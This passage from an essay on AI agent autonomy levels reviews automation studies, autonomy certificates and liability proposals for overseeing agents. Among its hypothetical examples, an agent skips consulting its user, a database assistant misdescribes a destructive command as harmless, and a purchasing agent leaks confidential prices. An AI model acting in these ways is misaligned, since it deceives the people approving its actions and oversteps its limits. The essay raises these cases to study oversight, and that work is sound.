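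*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator. The crews followed realistic procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of automation. Their awareness of the situation increased with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The expected effects on workload and on performance after failures did not appear.

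Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation), reply that the simulator study did not properly test the lumberjack effect, which concerns failures of the software itself. In the simulator, a valve failed to close while the software that guided the crews kept working, and working software may well help a crew deal with a broken valve.

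Their other objections vary in strength. The experiment didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't test half of the predicted trade-off. To test awareness, the experimenters asked crews which readings mattered rather than what the readings were, so crews could do well through general knowledge of the plant. The crews' own ratings of how far automation left them out of the loop did fit the predicted effect. Wickens and colleagues also suspect that the experiment had too few crews, which might explain the missing effects but not the increase in awareness.

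Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how well the effect applies to complex work. Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion in their response, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020).

Mica Endsley, a leading researcher on situation awareness, also considers that conclusion unsupported, citing conceptual errors and limitations in the study's method. Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* describes an "automation conundrum" in which people who oversee automation become less aware of the situation and less able to take over as the automation becomes more extensive and reliable. If this is right, a reliable purchasing agent could leave the office manager out of practice when it breaks down.

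But Endsley's own research with David Kaber shows why designers shouldn't expect steady gains from moving up the levels. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people and a computer performed significantly worse when they proposed options together than when either proposed them alone, even though the shared arrangement is easy to place between the other two in order of automation.

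### The conditions on an autonomy certificate

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates for AI agents, each covering a stated set of tools and environment. To get one, a developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The issuer, which could be a government institute, a non-profit organisation or a company, would run its own tests before granting the certificate.

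Tests can't prove that an agent never exceeds its level. An agent that fails to consult its user when it should in 1% of tasks would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300 tasks in a test and getting the certificate, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. If it then did 1,000 similar tasks a week, it would fail to consult its user in about ten of them. For level 1, a program that blocks every unapproved action would give better assurance than more tests.

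The stated tools and environment matter at least as much as the level, because the database assistant could get a level 1 certificate no matter what its credentials let it access. A hospital would need the level to know whether the assistant asks first, and the tools and environment to know what it can reach. The certificate is useful because it gives both, which makes it a short profile rather than a single rank.

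The level is more useful by itself to a developer who wants several agents to work together. Feng and colleagues point out that a system of only level 1 agents would stall, because every agent would wait for someone to assign it a task. Level 5 agents might communicate so little that the system would be hard to steer or correct. A developer can foresee both problems from the levels without knowing what each agent's tools can do.

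### Levels that decide who pays

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025) proposes five levels to help courts decide who is liable when an agent causes harm. The policy brief, published by the European think tank interface, takes British law on automated vehicles as its model. Under that law, when a car is driving itself, the company behind the system is responsible for driving offences instead of the person in the driver's seat. After an accident, the insurer pays the victim promptly and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

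Soder and colleagues similarly want liability to move from users to developers as users lose control. Even a simple scale doesn't determine the level at which this should happen, and their brief is inconsistent about it. In the summary, the shift begins at level 3, but the main text keeps liability mostly with users at level 3 and moves it away from them at levels 4 and 5.

The levels depend on how broad the agent's tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and what outside tools it can use. These don't always rise together, as the invoice checker and the database assistant show, so a court would have to decide which mattered more before it could use the level.

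Soder and colleagues also use levels to consider where strict liability might apply, which would make a developer liable for harm even if it took reasonable care. They think agents at levels 1 to 3 are unlikely to be dangerous enough to justify it, while agents at level 5 may be. At level 4, the answer depends on built-in checks, such as limits on where the agent can act or a requirement that a person approve its transactions, so a court that had examined those checks would learn little more from the agent's level.

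A strict link between level and liability would also reward users for removing safeguards. Suppose the firm that uses the purchasing agent stops the agent's hourly reports and takes the buyer off call. The agent would then be under less human control, so its level may rise and liability may move to the developer, who has changed nothing. Soder and colleagues foresee that users might deploy highly autonomous agents carelessly if they expected to escape liability, and argue that neither users nor developers should escape it completely. The court would then have to ask who removed the safeguards and whether that was reasonable.

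The opposite problem can arise at level 1. If the database assistant describes a command as deleting a test table when it would really delete the patient records, the person who approves it has only nominal control. Real control depends on whether that person could have discovered the error, which the level doesn't show.

Soder and colleagues describe their allocations as rules of thumb, and the levels are easier to defend as such. They give developers an incentive to build in approvals and off-switches, and they give courts a starting point that can be abandoned when the facts support a different conclusion. Soder and colleagues also acknowledge two gaps in the comparison with cars: Britain requires automated vehicles to be officially authorised before they go on the road, while agents have no equivalent requirement, and nobody has settled how to assign agents to the levels in practice.

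### Compromises tested on the five agents

A firm could set each agent's tier by its highest score on any property. With the scores used earlier, every agent except the purchasing agent would be in tier 3, so the database assistant would no longer avoid inspection by asking for approval. But if a tier 3 review takes five days and a tier 2 review takes two, the firm would spend 22 days on reviews, three fewer than if it gave every agent the full review. Five of those 22 days would go to reviewing an agent that can only flag invoices.

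Another option is to keep the level and attach a short note, as some film classification boards do when they print "strong violence" beside an age rating. With Feng and colleagues' levels, the labels might look like this:

| Agent | Level | Note |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice checker | 5 | Can only flag invoices; nobody on call |
| Database assistant | 1 | Can delete the whole database |
| Research agent | 5 | Picks its own questions; closed sandbox |
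| Purchasing agent | 4 | Spends money within a limit; somebody can respond every hour |
| Unattended purchasing agent | 5 | Spends money within a limit; nobody on call |

These labels distinguish all five agents and take seconds to read. But somebody has to decide what goes in the note, and a developer will prefer "asks before every command" to "can delete the whole database". A standard form could prevent this by requiring the worst action the agent can take and the name of whoever can stop it. The notes also have no effect if the firm's rules refer only to the number. The hospital that exempted level 1 agents from inspection would still exempt the database assistant, however clear its label was.

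The third option is a separate level for each function. Endsley's slide set *Situation awareness and the future of automation* plots levels of autonomy against functions such as guidance and targeting, so that a designer can choose a level for each. On Reavis's scale, the purchasing agent might be at level 3 for orders within its list and limit, and at level 1 for all others. A manager could then see which orders need approval.

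The database assistant is at level 1 for reading, changing and deleting records, so the levels themselves add nothing. The list of functions helps because it shows that the agent can delete records. An assessor who listed all three functions as "managing the database" would hide this again.

Assigning a separate level to each function also takes more work. A firm with 200 agents and ten functions for each would have to assign and update 2,000 levels. Jamieson and Skraaning warn that splitting levels this way can end in a description of each particular arrangement, with no general predictions that designers can use.

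Two functions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. Suppose the firm lets the purchasing agent read its confidential contracts without asking, because reading changes nothing, and email suppliers without asking, because most emails are routine. A reviewer who considered each function separately might approve both, and the agent could then send one supplier the prices the firm had agreed with another.
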